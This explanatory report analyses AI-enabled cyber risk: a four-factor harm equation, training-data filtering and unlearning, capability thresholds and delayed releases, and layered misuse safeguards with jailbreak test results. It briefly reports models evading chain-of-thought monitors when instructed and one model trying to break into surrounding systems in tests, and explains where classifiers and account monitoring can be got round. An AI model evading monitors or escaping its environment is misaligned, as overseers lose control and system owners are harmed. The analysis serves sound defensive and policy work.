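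Even if AI only makes attacks faster and cheaper, the effect can be large. If an attacker succeeds against one target in a hundred, trying a thousand targets instead of ten raises the expected number of victims from 0.1 to ten, without any improvement in skill. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. For now, the frameworks are noisy, which helps defenders detect attacks, but the NCSC warns that this may not last if the next ones prioritise stealth.

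## From capability to expected harm: a model with numbers

A test on a cyber range measures what a model can do under the tester's conditions. The harm the model causes outside the test also depends on which attackers use it and which targets they choose. An unchanged model can become more dangerous if more criminals start using it.

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it considered the model dangerous enough to justify a security initiative costing more than $100 million. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Equal scores don't show that the two models were equally dangerous, or that Anthropic exaggerated. Judging either claim requires an estimate of what attackers would do with each model.

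Developers mostly manage the risk with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must apply stronger protections. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) objects that capabilities are "only the source of risk" and proposes estimating the harm itself. A forecast that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion is much easier to refute than a forecast that AI will raise the risk "significantly", and a regulator can compare the dollar figure with a limit. The industry's advice is less demanding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) asks developers to state which tools, skills and resources an attack needs, and how capable different attackers are. Writing an equation for harm requires turning most of these assumptions into numbers.

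### The equation

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Malcolm Murray of the research organisation SaferAI and colleagues measure risk in dollars of damage per year. They multiply four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

"Expected" here means the average over all the ways the year might go, weighted by probability. The equation suits ordinary cybercrime, which causes harm through many separate incidents. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that companies' safety frameworks typically focus instead on single events that cause large-scale harm.

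To succeed, an attacker must complete several steps, such as getting in, running harmful software, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. The probability of success is the probability of the first step, multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on through the last step. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

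Small gains at each step therefore compound. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds with probability 0.55, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. If each probability rises by less than four percentage points, to 0.588, the attack succeeds about 7% of the time, which is 40% more often. Defenders benefit in the same way from making every step slightly harder.

It also limits how much a model can add by being good at only some of the steps. An attacker who fails half the time at one essential step can't succeed more than half the time overall, even if they do everything else perfectly. For some attacks, one step matters so much that analysts build the whole estimate around it. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* does this for worms, which are programs that spread between machines by themselves. It identifies the primary bottleneck as developing "elite exploits",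 which work against widely used software without any action by the user.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, that 5% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. The groups make 1,000 attempts a year, 50 of them succeed, and the expected harm is $100 million. Now suppose that AI brings in new groups, lets each group try more often, raises the success rate and makes each success a little more damaging.

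| Factor | Without AI | AI multiplies it by | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 groups | 1.2 | 60 groups |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 1.4 | 7% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | 1.1 | $2.2 million |
| Expected annual harm | $100 million | about 2.8 | about $277 million |

The largest single increase is 50%, but together they nearly triple the harm.

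The $100 million is the baseline risk, the expected harm if attackers had no useful AI. The extra $177 million is the marginal risk, the harm that AI adds. A count of AI-assisted attacks measures neither. The right baseline depends on the decision. A government planning its defences may want to compare the present with a world without AI. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare it with the models attackers already have, and the marginal risk may be much smaller.

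Because the factors multiply, subtraction cannot divide the $177 million increase among them. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. For a product, this means comparing logarithms, which add where the factors multiply. In the example, the extra attempts account for about 40% of the increase, the higher chance of success for 33%, the new attackers for 18% and the higher damage for 9%.

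Upstream measures act on the multipliers in the table. Refusing to help beginners may keep new groups out, and withholding a model that can run attacks unaided may limit the number of attempts. Even a perfect upstream measure leaves the baseline unchanged, because the original 50 groups attacked without AI. Whether or not the attacker uses AI, defensive measures lower the probability of success and damage limitation lowers the cost of each success. Deterrence reduces the number of attackers or their attempts.

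Halving any one factor halves the total, so the equation alone gives no reason to target one factor over another. In practice, a measure can affect more than one. Good backups, for example, reduce what an attack costs a company and make the company less likely to pay a ransom, which may lead some criminals to give up ransomware attacks.

### Estimating the baseline

Murray and colleagues applied the equation to nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states running their top-priority operations. The scenarios are invoice fraud by amateurs, data theft with purchased logins, the sale of stolen access, attacks that flood a service until it stops working, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of smaller and larger electricity networks, and espionage against a weapons manufacturer. For each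 scenario, they first estimated the baseline from historical data and had a cybersecurity expert review the estimate.

They publish one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks by groups of about ten people on companies with 75 to 250 employees. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and these groups also steal data and threaten to publish it. The estimate is 10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × about $0.8 million, or roughly $102 million a year.

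The figure of ten groups shows how much such numbers depend on judgement. Murray and colleagues started from an estimated 700 criminal teams that rent ransomware from its makers, and assumed that about 200 were the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those attack companies of this size, 40% of that group both lock and steal data, and 29% of the teams still left get in by the method in the scenario. That left about ten, with a plausible range from one to 40. For attempts per year, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400, and they settled on 200.

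The success rate of 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, each between 50% and 90%. The damage is $650,000 to get the business running again and $165,000 for the ransom, which allows for the 70% of victims who pay nothing. Recovery therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the harm.

As a check, Murray and colleagues extrapolated the groups' ransom income to all such criminals and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide for 2024. The two figures agree reasonably well for such rough inputs, but the comparison tests only the ransoms, which are the smaller part of the damage.

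### Adding AI

No one has direct data on how the number of ransomware groups changes with AI models' test scores. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to estimate the relationship, using two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. *BountyBench* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, uses 25 systems with real, complex code and tests whether a model can detect, exploit or patch vulnerabilities in them. Murray and colleagues used only the scores from its detection tasks.

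The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts what value each factor would have if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part, and they worked only on the scenario of ransomware against smaller companies. After a first round, the experts discussed their reasons in a workshop led by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, and then estimated again.

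The experts disagreed about the number of attackers. Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, once the leading operation, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI doesn't supply a deposit or a criminal reputation. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code. The experts also made mistakes. For example, one estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

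A full round of human estimates takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst, and asked each version the same questions. For comparison, they also ran the simulation on the human experts' scenario. The simulated probabilities stayed within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

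Finally, they combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values to get a total. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a spread of possible totals. The spread is more useful than a product of best guesses because the ranges are wide and lopsided, so a few high draws can raise the average far above the most likely total.

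### What the estimates showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical model that could reliably solve both benchmarks. At the 2025 level, expected harm increased most for invoice fraud by amateurs, but low-skilled attackers did not consistently gain more than skilled ones.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when nothing else changes. At least part of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact of those ranges.

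For ransomware against smaller companies, the most likely values changed like this. The two columns with AI come from the simulated experts.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running harmful software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
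| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Most of the changes are modest, as in the invented example, and have their effect because they are multiplied together. The slight fall from 61% to 60% makes little sense, since the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can. Murray and colleagues found several such reversals in the simulated experts' estimates. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, in some comparisons more than ten times larger.

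No single factor drove the increase across all scenarios, which somewhat supports using several kinds of measures. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought criminals would hold back because they feared the police or lacked equipment. That looks doubtful after the cheap, automated attacks of autumn 2026.

### Wide ranges and outdated tests

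Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and recommend them only for comparisons, such as ranking risks. The wide ranges support this advice. For ransomware against smaller companies with 2025's AI, the simulated totals run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, after leaving out the lowest and highest 5%. For the stronger hypothetical model, they run from $30 million to $2.9 billion, so the two ranges largely overlap. Comparing the two AI capability levels may still be more reliable than either total, because an expert who overestimates the number of groups probably does so at both levels.

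The benchmarks are also out of date. When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, they put the best model's Cybench score at 55%. According to the website AI World, scores rose from about 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 100% on the first attempt for Mythos Preview. By then, Anthropic had called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". On Cybench, a model like the study's hypothetical one already exists, and the study's "state of the art" column is no longer current. Cybench also can't distinguish Mythos Preview from a stronger model.

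BountyBench is harder to update. The 2025 estimate was based on an OpenAI system that had found five of the flaws, or 12.5%. These ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47 tasks. Murray and colleagues treated this record as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks, most of which the system had not solved. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that the public scores did not include newer models. GPT-6 Astra has since found zero-days in current products during Irregular's tests, so 12.5% is almost certainly far too low for the best models of late 2026.

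Newer tests could replace both. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several companies are developing benchmarks closer to real operations, and quotes a warning from Stanford that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in tests, which would give experts better evidence about the steps where attackers risk being noticed. To update the estimates, experts would still have to judge again what each new score implies for every factor.

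### Partial success, reactions and rare disasters

The equation treats each step as all or nothing. In the ransomware scenario, an attacker who steals a company's data but fails to lock its files counts as having failed, although the company still has to investigate, repair its systems and perhaps pay to keep the data private. A failed attack can also help the next attacker. RAND observed one AI model building on another model's progress in the same system, which saved time and money. Because the equation leaves out such cases, it probably understates the harm.

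Holding defences constant has the opposite effect. Murray and colleagues did so because they considered attackers likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Yet the OpenAI system that found 12.5% of BountyBench's flaws could patch 90% of the benchmark's flaws when given a description of each. A model of harm that counts only attackers' use of AI is therefore incomplete. GovAI says that AI's net effect on cybercrime could even be beneficial, but that confirming this would require better modelling and data.

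The four factors also change together, because people react to each other. If ransomware becomes more profitable, more criminals will take it up, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on security. Adjusting the factors one at a time can miss this. Experts could instead estimate the total annual damage directly, allowing for these reactions themselves. But two experts could then give different totals without anyone knowing whether they disagreed about the attackers, the defences or the cost of recovery. Splitting the question into parts shows where they disagree, but whoever builds the equation then decides how the parts combine.

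An average can also hide rare disasters. A 1% chance each year of a worm that causes $10 billion in damage has an expected harm of $100 million a year, the same as that of the 50 invented groups, but a government would prepare for the two very differently. Murray and colleagues accept that experts find extreme outcomes hard to estimate, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

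The most important assumption for upstream measures is that attackers in all nine scenarios can use the AI's full capabilities, with no refusals, monitoring or account checks. Murray and colleagues considered adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but left it out because determined attackers could already get most capabilities at the time. Their results therefore don't measure how effective model controls are.

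Anyone who adds that factor should apply it only to the harm that AI adds, because an attacker who can't use the model can still attack without it. Suppose safeguards in the invented example prevent half of the attackers who want the model from using it. Expected harm is then the $100 million baseline plus half of the $177 million that AI adds, or about $189 million. Halving the whole $277 million would give about $139 million, which is too low because it assumes the safeguards also stop attacks that don't need AI.

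## Limits on capability: training, thresholds and delayed release

Safeguards restrict what people can get from a model that already exists. A developer can also reduce the hazard directly by leaving material out of the training data, training the model to be worse at a skill, pausing training, withholding a finished model or protecting it from theft. Each of these measures has drawbacks for the developer, and most also disadvantage people who would have used the model for defence.

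### Choosing the training data

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text and code. In data filtering, the developer leaves out material on a dangerous subject, so the model should know little about it.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on four specialised subjects, including cybersecurity. They trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, scientific papers and code, plus about 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on each subject. They scored each model on a subject by the share of an ordinary training run needed to predict text about that subject equally well. A model trained on all the data scores 1, and a model with all knowledge of the subject removed would score 0.

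Filtering worked well when every document had a correct label. When the researchers labelled only half the data, the filtered models scored 0.85 on subjects that filtering was meant to remove, because they had learned them from unlabelled documents. The team's own method, which adds a small module to the network for each subject, scored 0.60. Documents about cybersecurity always update the cybersecurity module but only sometimes update the rest of the network, and the developer can later switch the module off. Once a module has specialised, it also seems to absorb much of what the model learns about its subject from unlabelled documents.

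Modules also save money if a developer wants several versions of a model, such as one with security knowledge for defenders and one without it for everybody else. Producing five versions takes five training runs with filtering but only one with modules.

Both methods removed more as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues have not tested them on models as large as the leading ones. A bigger reservation is that the cybersecurity material consisted of academic papers, while ordinary code stayed in the training data, and the score measured how well a model predicts text. The results therefore don't show whether the models could still find a flaw in a program. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which filtering out security papers would not remove.

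The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to undo. Someone who has a model's parameters can try to teach it the missing material by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by actively suppressing a subject during pretraining. At one billion parameters, restoring the model's medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Hacking overlaps far more than medicine does with the programming knowledge that developers want to keep, so it is doubtful that this figure would apply to hacking.

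Filters also discard useful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents removes too much. Much security knowledge is also dual-use, so the same passage can help both defenders and attackers.

### Training a skill down

Developers can try to train away a skill that a model has already learned, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning rarely lasts when someone else has the model's parameters. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed it.

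Unlearning can also damage skills that the developer wants to keep. Checking a patch, for example, requires understanding how an attacker would trigger the flaw and testing whether they still can. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) lists patch verification, firmware analysis and intrusion detection among the defensive tasks that share foundations with automated exploitation. A network uses many of the same parameters for both, so training that weakens one tends to weaken the other.

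In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) measured this trade-off in biology. They tried several methods on a 14-billion-parameter model, then gave it multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and on harmless subjects.

| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Training the model to refuse | 1.9% | 47.9% |
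| Unlearning (a method called RMU) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Marking hazardous text | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Refusal training suppressed the most hazardous knowledge, but the model also began refusing harmless questions. Unlearning looks much better in the table, with a score on hazardous questions close to chance. But when Lee and colleagues had the model write its own answers instead of choosing from options, at least one of three AI judges found usable detail in 13.8% of its answers to hazardous questions.

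The last row is the researchers' own method. They put a marker before hazardous passages in training, teach the model to answer dangerous questions only when the marker is present, and never supply the marker to customers. The model keeps its knowledge, so the method is a safeguard and offers no protection if someone steals the parameters. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were generally better at refusing only the hazardous questions, which is a difficulty for advocates of removing that knowledge. The method also compared well with the alternatives in a cybersecurity test.

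Results for cyber skill itself conflict. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that greatly reduced a model's performance on questions about offensive cybersecurity, with little effect on general computing questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that existing unlearning methods left models "practically unusable for code generation", and proposed a gentler one. The difference may lie in the tasks, because a model can lose facts about hacking and still answer questions about computers, while writing a program draws on the same understanding of code that an attacker needs.

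At least one leading developer has tried to reduce a commercial model's cyber skills during training. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement gives no figure for the effect. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the experiment worked. Opus 4.7 was better at software engineering than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so the attempt did not prevent progress in programming.

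Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model beat the previous Opus model at cyber tasks, although the company had not specifically trained it for them. Opus 5 was still far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities, even though it matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests. General ability evidently doesn't completely determine exploitation skill. A gap between the two would be valuable, because maintainers rarely need exploits. It is unclear whether developers can create such a gap deliberately or keep it open as models improve.

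### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Capability thresholds change only the protections around the model, not its abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can, with no human help, find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. The second is that, when someone gives it only a general goal, it can work out a new way to attack a hardened target and carry out the whole attack.

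No single test can settle whether a model meets these conditions, since evaluators have to decide how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one is. OpenAI combined several kinds of evidence on Astra. The model scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. In that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which Irregular had switched off in its own test, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

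The case developed over less than a month:

- **7 August.** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It introduced stricter security controls and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes. Other work on the model continued.
- **1 September.** OpenAI judged that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. By then, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections.
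- **3 September.** It released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, but restricted advanced cybersecurity work, at first to a small group of testers.

OpenAI deserves credit for acting on 7 August, when it had doubts but no firm conclusion and could have kept testing to avoid the extra work. But the threshold delayed the public release by weeks at most, and Astra launched only two days after it was judged Critical. The framework is designed to allow this. Even a model at Critical, the highest threshold, may go on sale once the company believes that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

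The safeguards were also uneven. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within authorised limits and resisting misuse. But it was also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the working notes that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers instructed it to.

### Pausing a training run

In the summer of 2026, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Unlike the 7 August threshold, which concerned Astra's capabilities, this pause concerned OpenAI's training environments. The company used the two weeks to isolate and monitor them better.

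OpenAI then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold. In these runs, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, but some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI recreated the conditions of the incident to test whether its newer model, Astra, behaved better. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while OpenAI reports that Astra never did. Astra had received new training to respect such limits, so the pause alone can't explain its better behaviour.

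A pause delays the developer's next model but does not change models already in use. The delay gives defenders more time and lets the developer repair its own security, but the developer loses ground to competitors that keep training. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in the autumn, so at least two leading companies have voluntarily made short pauses despite this disadvantage.

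### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. It gave the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026), the company thought that the software industry needed time to prepare. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that Mythos Preview's success rate at reproducing known vulnerabilities was 83% across 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

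Anthropic does not appear to have applied a published cyber threshold like OpenAI's. Its July system card, for example, reports cyber tests separately from the tests required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which cover chemical and biological weapons and AI research. A company that relies on its own judgement can respond to a danger that nobody specified in advance, but outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it should have acted sooner, or at all.

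Anthropic had to develop safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse before a general release. It tried new safeguards on the less capable Opus 4.7, then launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first Mythos-class model open to everyone. Anthropic had withheld general access for nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

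Anthropic held back the whole model, which delayed access for defenders outside the chosen group and for people who wanted to use it for medicine or ordinary programming. With Astra, OpenAI released the model and restricted only the most dangerous use. This gave the public most of the benefit at once, but it relies on safeguards that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Withholding a model also works only as long as no competitor offers a similar one. Saebo and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as good at cyber tasks, became available through ordinary chat and programming tools soon after Anthropic's announcement. Attackers could therefore try to get similar help elsewhere during part of those nine weeks.

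### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies the parameters, or weights, of a withheld model can run it unsupervised and remove its safeguards. Most of the other limits therefore depend on keeping the weights secure. Filtering is the main exception, because a thief can't steal knowledge that the model never acquired. The removable modules of Roland and colleagues would help only if the developer had deleted them from the stolen copy. If the developer had only switched them off for some customers, the thief would get them too.

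For Astra, OpenAI strengthened its protection of the weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and moved tests into isolated environments. It also encrypted checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Some of these controls, such as network isolation, make it harder both for a thief to reach the model and for the model to reach outside systems during tests.

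OpenAI's controls slow research. Staff have to work through restricted systems, and the company had to pause some projects until they met the new standard. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the protection justifies the delays, because OpenAI listed the controls but published no evidence of how well they would withstand a determined intelligence service.

### Who should decide

In all of these cases, the developer judged its own model. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, then decided that Astra met it and that the safeguards were good enough. It promised to let government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model, but kept the decision to release it. AISI published results supporting the Critical rating on 1 December, almost three months after the launch. A company making this decision loses sales for every week it delays the release, and may lose its lead.

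Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that competition can push companies to cut corners, but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it can also do the opposite. When recruits choose a company for its safety practices, he says, its rivals become more interested in copying those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

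The essay, published on 30 November, proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies. It also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that the government have the power to block training or releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the wait a "speed limit" and says Anthropic already observes a 14-day version.

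The wait would affect cyberattacks indirectly, by slowing the arrival of the next, more capable model. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, the rule covers a company's use of a model in its own research. The company could presumably still sell that model to the public on the first day, and attackers could use it. The power to block a release would affect attackers' access more directly, but only if officials could evaluate a model in time. On the Astra schedule, they would have had 27 days from the first public warning.

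OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new level. Replacing each company's own thresholds with shared ones would give a cautious company less reason to fear that a rival would go ahead without the same checks.

Legislation has so far lagged far behind AI development. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on an earlier essay by Amodei. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but eleven weeks after the essay there were still no new laws. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a country could begin alone by controlling when developers within its borders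 may build models above a given capability level. These controls would not delay developers elsewhere.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that audits and risk assessments are largely fixed costs, which a large company can absorb but a small one can't, and that they would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

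Some supporters of regulation also distrust the AI companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no rules are needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic was winning it. Rules that slow everyone down could protect that lead. This is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies write the rules, but delayed releases and audits could still reduce risk.

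Sacks's argument about cost depends on which models a law covers. Amodei's outline is for frontier AI, and a law that applied only to the few most capable models would spare most small companies. But it would also miss smaller downloadable models. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates have long worried about these models because users can customise them and leave few guardrails in place. Extending the law to these models would close that gap but impose the costs that Sacks objects to.

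## Controls on use: safeguards, account checks and access for verified defenders

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite rating its cyber capability Critical, and relied on safeguards to keep attackers from using that capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards, some of which check a single request or answer, while others check an account's activity over time. Defenders who verify their identity can apply to have some restrictions relaxed.

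### A request's path through the layers

The first safeguard is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse requests that break the company's cyber policy, including prompts written to trick it into helping. The model can read the conversation, but it can't check who is asking or whether they own the system they want to test. It may therefore help an attacker who has a plausible story, or refuse a defender who describes legitimate work badly.

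Separate classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort text into categories, check the conversation. A fast classifier decides whether the subject is cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model reads the answer, compares it with a list of prohibited kinds of help and blocks anything above the permitted level of risk. The fast check keeps running costs down, but if it misses a cybersecurity request, the slower model never examines the answer. Judging the answer is also difficult because defenders and attackers often need the same technical content.

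For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it generates text. If a classifier predicts harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. These classifiers may catch a request whose wording hides its purpose. OpenAI has to retrain them for every model because activation patterns differ.

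None of these checks works well if someone divides an attack into harmless-looking pieces and asks for them on different days, so OpenAI also reviews activity across an account's conversations. A long record makes persistent malicious behaviour easier to recognise, but a professional penetration tester's record can look much like a criminal's. OpenAI can't see the pieces an attacker got from another company's model.

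If an account looks risky, OpenAI can switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use work it does for other customers. An honest researcher who is misjudged loses a lot of help at once. OpenAI can also restrict certain features, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. Automated systems, and sometimes people, review accounts after the event. They have more evidence than a classifier does, but by then the user may already have what they wanted. If a business serves many people through one OpenAI account, it can label each person's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

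A separate monitor looks for harm that no user intended, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. It reads the model's working notes and actions and can pause a task that seems to go beyond the user's instructions. Because the monitor runs alongside the task, the model may do damage before the monitor pauses it.

### What the 91.5% measures

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets around a model's safeguards. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used other AI models to write the prompts. It switched off the production classifiers, so the test measures only the first layer of safeguards, the models' own refusals.

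The comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favour. OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts also came from the kinds of automated attacker that OpenAI had used in training. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so they are a fairer test of whether the improvement extends to new attacks. Astra's 95% confidence interval, 88.4% to 94.4%, is well above GPT-5.6 Sol's, so chance does not explain the gap.

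The figure is not the probability of stopping a persistent attacker. Suppose that each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or about 59%.

(This matches GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate by coincidence.) Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead gives 44% and 71%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%.

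The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it could overstate or understate an attacker's chances. If the model fails only on a few unusual kinds of prompt, someone who hasn't found one gains little by repeating similar prompts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the calculation suggests. OpenAI ran another test with automated attackers that adapt in this way, and counted a model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

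Account monitoring is meant to stop an attacker from making ten attempts with the same chance of success each time. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI bans an account after three failures, the chance of success on that account falls from 59% over ten attempts to about 23%. The attacker can try again from a new account, so the benefit of a ban depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

Carrying out an attack also takes much more than one prohibited answer. If an attacker needs a different trick for each step, the safeguards have several chances to stop them. A universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request, removes that advantage. Developers therefore search specifically for universal jailbreaks, with all the safeguards switched on. OpenAI's search found further weaknesses in Astra's safeguards, which it then addressed. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's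 criteria for severity, although OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked each attempt. These results are better evidence about the complete system than the 91.5%, but the testing period was limited and OpenAI chose the testers.

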